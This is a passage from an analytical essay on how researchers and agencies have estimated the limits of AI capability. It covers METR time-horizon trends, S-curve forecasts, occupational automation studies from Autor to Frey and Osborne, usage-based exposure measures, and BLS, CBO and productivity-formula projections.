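*Base* is the ability a model gets from its initial training and from later training that does not involve reasoning. *Reasoning* is what it gains from training to work through a problem in steps before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The reasoning term is zero for models without such training. The fit determines the two constants *γ*, and base and reasoning each follow an S-curve. When fitted to METR's records of which model solved which task, the base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. On this account, growth kept looking exponential because reasoning began to rise quickly just as base ability was levelling out. The forecast stays close to METR's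 until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

New models almost immediately exceeded the ceiling predicted by the simple S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which the fit placed in mid-2025. The best models then had horizons of roughly one and a half to two hours, so the fitted ceiling was only three or four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 and not among the 15 models, had a horizon of about five hours. For Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the confidence interval was above four hours.

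The two-part model did no better. In November 2026, METR published new estimates based on harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Extending METR's original trend from about 50 minutes in March 2025 would have given under seven hours by November 2026. Progress was therefore much faster than the exponential that Ge and colleagues had thought might be too optimistic. The comparison is inexact because the new tasks differ from the old ones, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

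A higher ceiling remains possible. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a post from early in the year, put the growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. If this was the true rate when the best horizon was five hours, then by the time the horizon reached 27 hours, the doubling time would have risen to about 4.7 months with a ceiling of 100 hours and 3.7 months with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, and stayed at 3.6 months with a ceiling of 10,000 hours. The unchanged rate is some evidence against a 100-hour ceiling, though weaker than it seems, because both published rates are averages over many models. It does not distinguish the two higher ceilings from each other or from no ceiling at all. The post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and reward, takes up so much of developers' computing budgets that its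 share can no longer grow as fast.

### One S-curve after another

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about technologies that improve through several components, each on its own S-curve. They model such a technology as the product of *k* logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially at *k* times the early growth rate of a single curve. Each time a component passes its inflection point, the product's growth rate drops by about that single-curve rate. With three components, it is about 3 times the single-curve rate, then 2, then 1, then close to 0. After the last inflection point, the product stays between a quarter of its maximum and its maximum.

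The theorem is correct, but it assumes a fixed number of components. If a new component appears each time an old one levels off, the growth rate never has to fall, and if a new one appears early, the rate rises for a while. The faster doubling since reasoning models appeared could be an example. Ge and colleagues say their model assumes a plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave it to specialists to judge whether there will be one. The horizons of existing models can't settle this, because they contain no information about components that nobody has invented yet.

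Population forecasts have met the same problem. In 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to US census counts from 1790 to 1910 and estimated a ceiling of about 197 million people. Their data covered far more of the curve than anyone has for AI, running almost to its inflection point in 1914.

| Year | Pearl and Reed's curve (millions) | Census (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122 | 123 |
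| 1950 | 149 | 151 |
| 1960 | 159 | 179 |
| 1970 | 168 | 203 |
| 2020 | 190 | 331 |

Pearl and Reed's curve forecast the US population very well for 30 years. By 1950 it had predicted several censuses that they had never seen, so a forecaster at the time would have had good reason to trust it. But the baby boom after the Second World War, which had no counterpart in the earlier data, pushed the population above the curve, and it passed the supposed ceiling in about 1967. The curve's accuracy up to 1950 was evidence about population growth under the conditions of the time, and the ceiling depended on those conditions lasting.

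### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A slowdown on a chart can also come from the test. Scores must level off as they near 100 per cent, even if the system taking the test keeps improving. Faults in the test can make them level off sooner. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it found some with confusing descriptions and some with errors in the scoring program. If a scoring program rejects correct answers to a tenth of the questions, the highest possible score is 90 per cent, and levelling off there looks the same on a chart as a system reaching its limit.

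METR chose time horizons partly to escape this problem, because hours have no upper bound. But measuring a long horizon still requires tasks that are hard enough. If each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success, as in the earlier example, an AI with a 40-hour horizon should solve about 16 of 19 eight-hour tasks, and one with an 80-hour horizon about 17. Chance alone moves the count by one or two, so the test cannot show which AI has the longer horizon. More precision has to come from more tasks, because repeating the same ones helps little. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI tried the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the attempts were independent.

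This is roughly what happened to METR's own set in 2026. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in its January revision, and noted in its February progress report that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. Cotra reported that by March, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and that the confidence interval was so wide because the set was nearly saturated. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. METR stopped adding models to the original version after Claude Mythos in May, and the harder tasks came out in November.

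Cotra's forecasts show how much depends on the tasks. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6, that seemed much too low, and Cotra guessed more than 100 hours on tasks like those in the existing set, if anyone could measure it. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, but the tasks were new and harder to compare with those Cotra had in mind, so the figure does not show that the January forecast was better.

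Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When they dropped this assumption and let the data for 26 AIs determine the relationship, their estimates predicted held-out results better on all 12 measures they used. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

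Tasks longer than about 30 hours are hard to construct and time, so nobody knows how difficulty changes with length beyond that point. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stall while AI keeps improving at the same pace. If it stays flat, the horizon could jump with little real improvement. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted an ability score that does not need converting into hours, and after rescaling it matched METR's horizons almost exactly. The horizon grows exponentially with this score, so progress that is exponential in hours is linear in ability. Whether progress counts as exponential therefore depends partly on the choice of unit.

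The longest tasks may be collections of shorter ones. Cotra points out that debugging one fault is hard to divide among several people, while most month-long software projects can be split among a team. If AI systems could divide work this way, those that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Their time horizon could then grow without limit even if their underlying ability barely improved. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because breaking up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

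### Progress on tasks that a program can check

A single trend also hides differences between kinds of work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. It warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks where answers can't be checked this way.

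Some of METR's November tests required judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports these results and adds that they did not surprise Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the essay on AI as normal technology. Kinniment and colleagues do find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But there are few such measurements and no long series of them, so an inflection point is even harder to see on these tasks than in software.

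Results from inside AI companies show a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes with 80 per cent success in OpenAI's and Google's own work against lengths extrapolated from test scores. The extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. People other than METR made these extrapolations, so the gap is stronger evidence against extrapolating than against METR's measurements. Company figures also depend on which tasks staff choose to hand over and how they judge success, and both can change while the AI stays the same.

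## How have studies of occupations decided what machines can do?

Economists who estimate how many jobs machines could take over usually go through a catalogue of occupations and judge which tasks the technology of their day could do. They seldom use trends in test scores. Whatever they judge impossible acts as the ceiling in their estimate, even if they don't call it one. Some of these judgments are more than twenty years old and can be compared with what machines have since done.

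### Work that follows rules

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task *routine* if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Their model of a computer was the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by reading instructions from punched cards. They argued that machines could not do tasks that people can do but cannot fully explain, because nobody could write the program. Their examples included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque.

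| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental work and dealing with people | Record-keeping, calculation, serving customers at a bank counter | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing, forming and testing hypotheses |
| Manual work | Picking and sorting, repetitive assembly | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks |

They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks, make people more productive in non-routine mental tasks, and have little effect on cleaners or truck drivers.

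This account fitted the past well. Autor and colleagues scored US jobs by the tasks they involved and expressed the average score for each kind of task as a percentile of its 1960 distribution, so every kind started at 50. By 1998, non-routine work with people had risen to 62 and routine mental work had fallen to 44. The shifts were concentrated in the industries that adopted computers fastest.

The routine test held as a limit on later machines for about ten years. Autor and colleagues had been careful to write that creative and flexible mental tasks "do not (yet)" lend themselves to computers, and they mentioned in a footnote that neural networks were under development. Those networks learn from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules. By 2013, engineers had made enough progress on city driving and handwriting that other economists used them as examples of what computers could do.

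### Seventy labels and a classifier

Those economists were Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, argued that engineers could already automate almost any task if they had enough data, apart from tasks that ran into one of three bottlenecks:

- **Perception and manipulation.** Robots struggled to recognise objects in cluttered places, handle irregular ones and recover after dropping something.
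- **Creativity.** Producing something new was easy for a computer, but programmers could not state clearly enough what makes a new thing good.
- **Social intelligence.** Computers could not reliably read people's emotions or respond to them, as negotiation and care require.

They turned this into a number in four steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They read each one's description in O\*NET and labelled it 1 if the best existing equipment could do all of its tasks, given plenty of data, and 0 if not.
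2. They described all 702 occupations in their data by nine O\*NET ratings linked to the bottlenecks. One was manual dexterity, on which screwing in a light bulb is a low level and open-heart surgery a high one.
3. They trained a classifier, a program that learned how the nine ratings went with the 70 labels, and used it to give every occupation a probability of automation.
4. They counted an occupation as high-risk if its probability was above 70 per cent, and added up the people working in it.

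Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of automation, 19 per cent at medium risk and 33 per cent at low risk. They thought machines could take over the high-risk jobs "perhaps over the next decade or two". They wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, but most people who repeated the 47 per cent figure left out this caution.

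They checked the classifier by training it on half of the labels and testing it on the other half, 100 times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled safe, it ranked the automatable one higher 89 per cent of the time. This means the labels followed the nine ratings consistently, but it is not evidence that the labels were right. If everyone who chose the labels had held the same mistaken belief about creativity, the classifier would have learned the mistake and scored just as well. *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, from the American Action Forum, a US think tank, similarly objects that choosing only the labels everybody agrees on does not remove a shared bias.

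The classifier also overrode some of the labels. The group had marked waiters as safe, for instance, but the classifier gave them a 94 per cent chance of automation. Frey and Osborne treated the labels as noisy measurements and regarded such changes as corrections. The United States had about 2.2 million waiters and waitresses in 2010, so this change accounted for about 1.6 of the 47 percentage points.

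Frey and Osborne expected automation to come in two waves with a "technological plateau" between them. Transport, office and factory jobs would be automated first, repair work would follow slowly as robots improved, and jobs that depended on creativity or social skill would be automated last. Of the three bottlenecks, the limit on manipulation has held up best. The limit on creativity has held up worst, in occupations to which they gave some of the lowest probabilities of automation, such as writers (3.8 per cent), developers of software applications (4.2 per cent) and mathematicians (4.7 per cent). Language models learned to write well from a vast number of examples and from people's ratings of their answers, without anyone having to define good writing for them.

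As evidence that machines had limited social skill, Frey and Osborne cited an annual contest in which chat programs had always failed to convince judges that they were human. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a similar test with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, which they instructed to play a character. Judges who chatted with it and with a real person for five minutes picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Holding a short conversation by text is far easier than calming a frightened patient, but the failure of earlier programs to do it was part of Frey and Osborne's evidence for the limit.

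Erdil quotes Frey and Osborne's remark that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency, and counts it among the failed predictions of AI's limits. The criticism fits the 2003 study better, because Frey and Osborne went on to argue that data was replacing rules. But it applies to their view of creativity, where they still assumed a programmer would have to spell out what people value.

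### How 47 per cent became 9 per cent

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn kept Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation but applied them to individual workers instead of whole occupations. They used an international survey in which people reported what they did at work. For the US respondents, they estimated how the probabilities varied with these tasks and with characteristics such as education and income, then used the result to predict each worker's probability. Only 9 per cent of US workers had a probability above 70 per cent. In the other countries, the share ranged from 6 per cent in Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in Germany and Austria.

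Their explanation is that people in occupations rated as high-risk spend part of their time on tasks that machines do badly, mostly dealing with other people. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation and shop assistants a 92 per cent chance, but only 24 per cent of the clerks and 4 per cent of the shop assistants did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact.

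Part of the drop is probably a statistical effect. Predictions from a regression vary less than the data behind them, so extreme values move towards the middle and fewer of them cross a high threshold. If half of all workers have a 95 per cent risk and the other half 5 per cent, then 50 per cent of workers are above a 70 per cent threshold. If the predictions shrink to 65 and 35 per cent, nobody is above it, although the average risk is still 50 per cent. Arntz and colleagues report that both ends of their distribution moved inwards. The OECD's 2018 follow-up study of 32 countries also shows how much the results depend on the threshold. According to the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018), the study put 14 per cent of jobs at a risk of at least 70 per cent and another 32 per cent in the next band down. Together they make 46 per cent, almost the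 same as the figure that caused alarm in 2013.

The 47 percent and 9 percent estimates therefore rest on the same judgment about what machines could do, which one group of researchers made around 2013. The estimates differ in how they apply that judgment to jobs. Arntz and colleagues added that experts tend to overrate machines at tasks that need flexibility, judgment or common sense. They also treated contact with people as protection against automation, but ten years later customer service was the occupation with the second-highest measured use of Anthropic's AI.

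### A midpoint that moved ten years

The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, estimated in *A Future That Works* (2017) that by 2055, give or take 20 years, machines could take over half of the work activities people did at the time. In *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (2023), published after the release of ChatGPT, it moved the range to between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045, ten years earlier than before.

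McKinsey's estimate changed because its method ties many activities to the same capabilities. Its analysts listed 18 capabilities that activities can require, such as understanding natural language or fine motor skills, and judged when machines would reach human level in each. An activity becomes automatable only when machines have every capability it needs, so if machines gain a widely shared capability early, the dates for many activities move at once. The earlier work gave 2027 as the earliest year in which machines might understand language as well as a typical person, and the 2023 report changed this to 2023. The dates also allow for costs and slow adoption, so they depend on more than what the most advanced machines can do. The new midpoint lies inside the 2017 forecast's range, but that range was 40 years wide, so this is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

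Besides the 2016 table by Andrew Ng, Erdil collects other forecasts that assumed later AI would resemble the AI of their day. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers what fraction of the distance to human ability their field had covered in the past 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers. An answer of one tenth, for example, implies another 180 years. Hanson's method gave a century or more. *Prediction Machines* (2018), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap, which was a fair summary of the systems of the time. Language models also fit this description in a sense, since they predict the next word, but it gave readers little reason to expect that predicting words would lead to working software.

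### Language models and scientific skill

In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *GPTs are GPTs*, the most widely used rating of tasks' exposure to language models. They sorted O\*NET tasks into three groups. A task was directly exposed if a chat model alone met the usual test of halving the time at equal quality, exposed with tools if meeting it would need additional software built on the model, and otherwise unexposed. People familiar with language models rated the tasks, and so did GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

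The main measure counts directly exposed tasks fully and tasks exposed with tools as half. A job with 20 tasks, of which 4 are directly exposed and 8 are exposed with tools, would score (4 + 8 × 0.5) / 20, or 40 per cent. It would score 20 per cent if only direct exposure counted and 60 per cent if the tools were certain to be built. On the main measure, about 80 per cent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 per cent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent were in occupations with at least half exposed. Eloundou and colleagues did not say when any of this would happen.

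They also compared the scores with the skills each occupation needs. Occupations that rely on writing and programming tended to be more exposed, while those that rely on science and critical thinking tended to be less exposed. They attributed this pattern to the language models of the time. Erdil argued in 2025 that it would not last, citing the evolutionary explanation usually given for Moravec's paradox.

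Two mathematical results from November 2026 support this. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Understanding AI*, a newsletter, reported that month that Anthropic's model Claude had found the proof. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Alpöge steered the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and the group that maintains Lean certified it the next day. On 24 November, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, according to Andreas Maier. This exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size, and many researchers had expected it to be 2.

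Eloundou and colleagues' raters judged every task in a mathematician's job to be exposed once tools were available, which seems inconsistent with the study's finding about scientific skill. This was the highest rating on the scale, and it applied equally to an AI that halves the time a mathematician spends on a calculation and to one that proves a theorem nobody had managed to prove in 167 years. The rating was correct, but readers could learn almost nothing from it about how far AI would go in mathematics.

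Mathematics was also unusually well suited to AI, because a program can check the answers. The 2026 proofs show that needing scientific skill does not by itself put a task beyond AI, but they tell us less about work that is harder to check, such as a chemist's hypothesis, which needs an experiment, or a policy adviser's recommendation, which may never be clearly shown to be right or wrong.

### Radiologists and truck drivers

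Experts have also expected too much of machines, or expected it too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience that "people should stop training radiologists now", because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Nine years later US hospitals were offering a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* (2025). AI did get good at reading many kinds of scan. But hospitals found that tools that did well in tests often did worse on the hospitals' own patients, and regulators and insurers were slow to accept a diagnosis without a doctor. Mousa also cites a study that found radiologists spend only about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spend the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching.

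Hinton drew a conclusion about a whole job from a claim about one task. Frey and Osborne did better, giving doctors a 0.4 per cent probability of automation, but they based this on the social and creative skill that medicine requires rather than on the small share of time spent on images.

With truck driving, by contrast, the technology itself came late. Autor and colleagues had judged that computers could not do the job. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne gave drivers of heavy trucks a 79 per cent chance of automation and taxi drivers 89 per cent. But according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of heavy-truck drivers in the United States rose from about 1.5 million in 2010 to about 2 million in 2024. Driving on an ordinary day turned out to be much easier to automate than handling the rare situations that cause crashes. By spring 2025, though, Waymo was selling over 250,000 driverless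 taxi rides a week in a few US cities, and that year Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" ends in 2033, so their forecast could still prove right about what machines can do, but it has already misled anyone who decided against training as a driver in 2013 because of it.

The method has a poor record with offshoring. Frey and Osborne modelled theirs on earlier studies in which economists used O\*NET to judge which jobs companies could move abroad. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, write that one such study found about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable, but most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later.

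### Measuring what people already use AI for

Massenkoff and McCrory's study, published in March 2026, combines the ratings with records of what people do with Claude. Their measure, *observed exposure*, counts a task if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Automated use counts fully, and use in which a person works with the AI counts half. A job's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each task takes. If a worker spends half the week on tasks that Claude automates, 30 per cent on tasks where it helps and 20 per cent on tasks where nobody uses it, the job scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 65 per cent.

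By Eloundou's ratings, 94 per cent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations are feasible for AI, but observed exposure covers only 33 per cent. Some of this gap comes from law and habit. For example, raters considered AI fully able to speed up authorising repeat prescriptions, but Massenkoff and McCrory did not observe Claude doing it.

The occupations at the two ends of the scale look very different from what the 2013 study led people to expect.

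| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability of automation | Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 99% | 67% |
| Computer programmers | 48% | 75% |
| Motorcycle mechanics | 79% | 0% |
| Dishwashers | 77% | 0% |
| Bartenders | 77% | 0% |
| Lifeguards | 67% | 0% |

The columns measure different things, since the 2013 figures include robots and the newer ones cover only language models. Even so, the pattern by income has reversed. Frey and Osborne found that the risk of automation fell steeply as wages and education rose. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure earned 47 per cent more than workers with no exposure, and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

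Researchers found no clear rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. Hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into exposed occupations had fallen by about 14 per cent since 2022, but this result was only just statistically significant.

Observed exposure counts a task only if raters judged it feasible in early 2023, when GPT-4 was new, so those ratings cap the score. If people start using Claude for a task the raters ruled out, the measure does not change. About 3 per cent of Claude use already fell on such tasks, though some of this may be misclassified. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the ratings would benefit from updating.

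Usage data also depend heavily on which users they cover. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) matched about 790,000 work-related chats from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations to O\*NET tasks. They found AI in use for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only 0.4 per cent of occupations, whereas an earlier Anthropic study had found 4 per cent. The public chats came from people with free access to ChatGPT, many using older models, and neither figure describes the whole workforce.

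### Testing AI on paid work

Records of use can't show whether the AI did the work well. Somerstep and colleagues therefore tested an AI agent, built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, on almost 5,000 simulated assignments in nine occupations. The agent usually followed the right sequence of steps, averaging 4.1 out of 5, but it got individual operations, such as calling the correct tool with the correct details, right only about 60 per cent of the time. A simulated colleague helped it finish more of the work but made its details less accurate. Kimi also wrote the assignments and simulated the tools and the colleague, so the test may be easier or harder than work in a real office.

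Two larger tests use real work, and their results appear to contradict each other. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, consists of 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, written by experienced professionals. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first round, they rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under 48 per cent of cases. OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for its GPT-5.2 that December. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. The best AI agent produced work that a client would accept on 2.5 per cent of them.

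Task length explains some of the difference. A GDPval task takes a professional about 7 hours on average, and a Remote Labor Index project takes about 29. The earlier illustration of time horizons assumed that each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. On that assumption, a model that succeeds on 48 per cent of 7-hour tasks should succeed on about 18 per cent of 29-hour ones, which is still seven times the actual result on the Remote Labor Index.

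The rest probably comes from the kind of work and how people judge it. GDPval tasks come with the relevant files and instructions, and the results are mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well. Many of the freelance projects involved animation, product design, architecture or video, where an AI has to produce a large file and then find the faults in it. Agents often delivered corrupted or incomplete files. A client also has to accept a freelance project as a whole, so one bad component can get it rejected, whereas a GDPval expert only has to prefer one document to another. Somerstep and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to each team making up its own tasks, so they base theirs on O\*NET. But O\*NET descriptions are short, and turning them into assignments also requires many choices.

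All of these scores are from 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. The gap between them still shows how much an estimate of the ceiling can depend on the tasks chosen. In autumn 2025, an economist could have concluded from GDPval that AI was about to match experts in most office work, or from the freelance projects that it could do almost nothing alone.

### What a rating can establish about the ceiling

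Good evidence that AI already does a task sets a minimum for the ceiling. If AI does 30 of an economy's 100 hours of work well enough for the people paying for it, the ceiling is at least 30 hours, unless the chips or power AI needs become scarce. Usage records are weaker evidence of this minimum than tests are, because people also use AI for things it does badly.

A judgment that AI cannot do a task describes only what AI could do when the judgment was made. AI has since made substantial progress on every example of non-routine mental work that Autor, Levy and Murnane listed in 2003, except perhaps managing others. It has made much less progress on their manual examples, and people still do nearly all cleaning. So a rating that a task is impossible for AI today deserves more trust if the obstacle is a robot's grip than if it is a lack of judgment or originality, although the physical limits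 may also be temporary.

Ratings go out of date for more than one reason. Yong Suk Lee (2026), in *Position: Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, points out that AI gains new abilities from tools, interfaces and new kinds of training data as well as from larger models, so the link between test scores and real work keeps shifting. He adds that performance on economically valuable tasks has become a goal in the design of AI systems. A published list of paid tasks on which AI fails can therefore become a list of targets for developers, and the lists most useful to economists may go out of date soonest.

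Economists could learn more by repeating one rating every year with the same questions. The results would show which kinds of task machines were becoming able to do, and how fast. But they could not go above 100 per cent of the tasks in today's catalogue, so they would miss any new kinds of work people might take up and how far AI could surpass people at the old kinds.

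## Which capabilities do standard economic projections assume?

Governments and economists also forecast how AI will affect employment and output across whole economies. These forecasts usually look about ten years ahead, and most assume that AI will still do roughly what it does now, but more cheaply and in more workplaces.

### The official job projections

Every year the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment in about 800 occupations ten years ahead, and students, career advisers and state governments use the results to plan. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), released on 27 August, projects total employment of 176.2 million jobs in 2035, up 5.9 million from 2025.

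AI has almost no influence on the total number of jobs BLS projects. BLS projects how many people will be available for work, then assumes full employment in the final year. If AI raised output per worker by the same amount in every industry, the projection would show more output but the same number of jobs. In this method, AI can shift workers between occupations but cannot cause mass unemployment, so the projected 5.9 million extra jobs are not evidence against it.

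BLS also assumes that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past. It warns in its technical note that if progress became much faster, its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results". Staff could allow for AI by raising projected productivity growth more in some industries than in others, but they have no data on how large the differences should be. State forecasts can inherit the assumption about the pace of progress, and Oregon's do, according to *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*.

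BLS staff adjust projections for individual occupations when they find convincing evidence. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) gives two examples from before generative AI. In the early 2000s, staff expected digital cameras to replace film and projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6 per cent between 2004 and 2014. It fell by two-thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800. In the 2010s, staff made no adjustment for self-driving trucks because they expected regulation and safety concerns to delay adoption, and the number of truck drivers kept growing. Their caution was right about trucks, but it led them to project only about a third of the job losses in photographic processing, even though digital cameras were already on sale.

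For the 2023–33 projections, staff used information available in June 2024 and expected AI to affect mainly occupations whose core tasks it could most easily copy "in its current form". They projected that the number of customer service representatives would fall by 5.0 per cent. They projected that the number of software developers would grow by 17.9 per cent, because they saw no clear evidence that higher productivity would outweigh the demand for more software. They also expected the number of lawyers to keep growing, partly because people have to catch the errors in AI's legal drafts. This last reason depends on an assumption about AI's capabilities, and it weakens if AI comes to make fewer mistakes than the lawyers who check it.

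BLS staff also considered AI agents in their latest projections, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. They expect office and administrative jobs to fall by 752,100, or 4.0 per cent, by 2035, while computer and mathematical jobs grow by 7.3 per cent. Raters had judged 94 per cent of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs feasible for AI, but employment can still grow if cheaper software makes people want much more of it, as BLS expects.

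Alongside the projections, BLS released *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, a table that sorts occupations by exposure to AI, from low to very high. The table combines three ratings of what AI could do with two records of what people use it for. The ratings reflect AI as it stood in mid-2023 or earlier, and one dates from 2020. BLS also converts each score into a rank among occupations, so no occupation would change category if AI could do twice as much of every job.

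### The budget forecast

In December 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, a report by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies Congress with economic forecasts, still called the direction, size and timing of AI's effects on the federal budget uncertain. CBO's February 2026 forecast projects that AI will make US output 1 per cent higher in 2036 than it would otherwise be (Bove, 2026, *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out*). That is about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. CBO (2026) projects that unemployment will fall to 4.2 per cent in 2032.

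The 1 per cent gain in CBO's forecast, which Quartz quotes, assumes wide adoption of "the generative AI applications currently in production". Better applications that arrive before 2036 would add to that gain. CBO lists growth from AI among the main uncertainties in its forecast, and Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the agency, told Columbia Gorge News that he would now assume a bigger boost.

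CBO (2026) is cautious partly because it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, which may not reflect a small chance of a very large effect. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that AI raises output by 1 per cent and a 20 per cent chance that it raises output by 20 per cent. The middle outcome is 1 per cent, but the average is 4.8 per cent. A forecaster could take very capable AI seriously and still publish a forecast of 1 per cent.

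### The productivity formula

Economists who estimate AI's contribution directly mostly use one short formula. It goes back to a 1978 result by the economist Charles Hulten: when an activity becomes cheaper to carry out, TFP rises by roughly the cost saving times the activity's share of the economy. If cleaning makes up 2 per cent of the economy and its cost falls by 10 per cent, TFP rises by about 0.2 per cent. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied this to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

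TFP gain ≈ share of work exposed × share of that worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of the cost

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs. Acemoglu's sum for ten years goes as follows:

1. About 20 per cent of the economy's work is exposed to AI.
2. Companies would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of that work, which is 4.6 per cent of the total.
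3. AI cuts the labour cost of those tasks by 27 per cent. Labour makes up 53.5 per cent of their cost, so the tasks become about 14.4 per cent cheaper.
4. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a TFP gain of 0.66 per cent, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

In a $30 trillion economy, 0.66 per cent is about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got a figure ten times as large. The last column of the table shows Acemoglu's result with one input at a time changed to their value.

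| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's result with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

Three inputs contribute to the gap. Aghion and Bunel assume an exposed share 3 times Acemoglu's, a profitable share 2.2 times his and a cost saving 1.5 times his, and these multiply to about 10. Their central estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year.

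Karger and colleagues give Aghion and Bunel's range as 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The top of that range matches the pair's separate comparison with the productivity booms after electricity and computers. With their other inputs unchanged, the formula alone gives 0.5 points only if companies find 37 per cent of exposed work worth automating, and 1.3 points only if they find 95 per cent worth automating.

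### Which inputs are assumptions about capability

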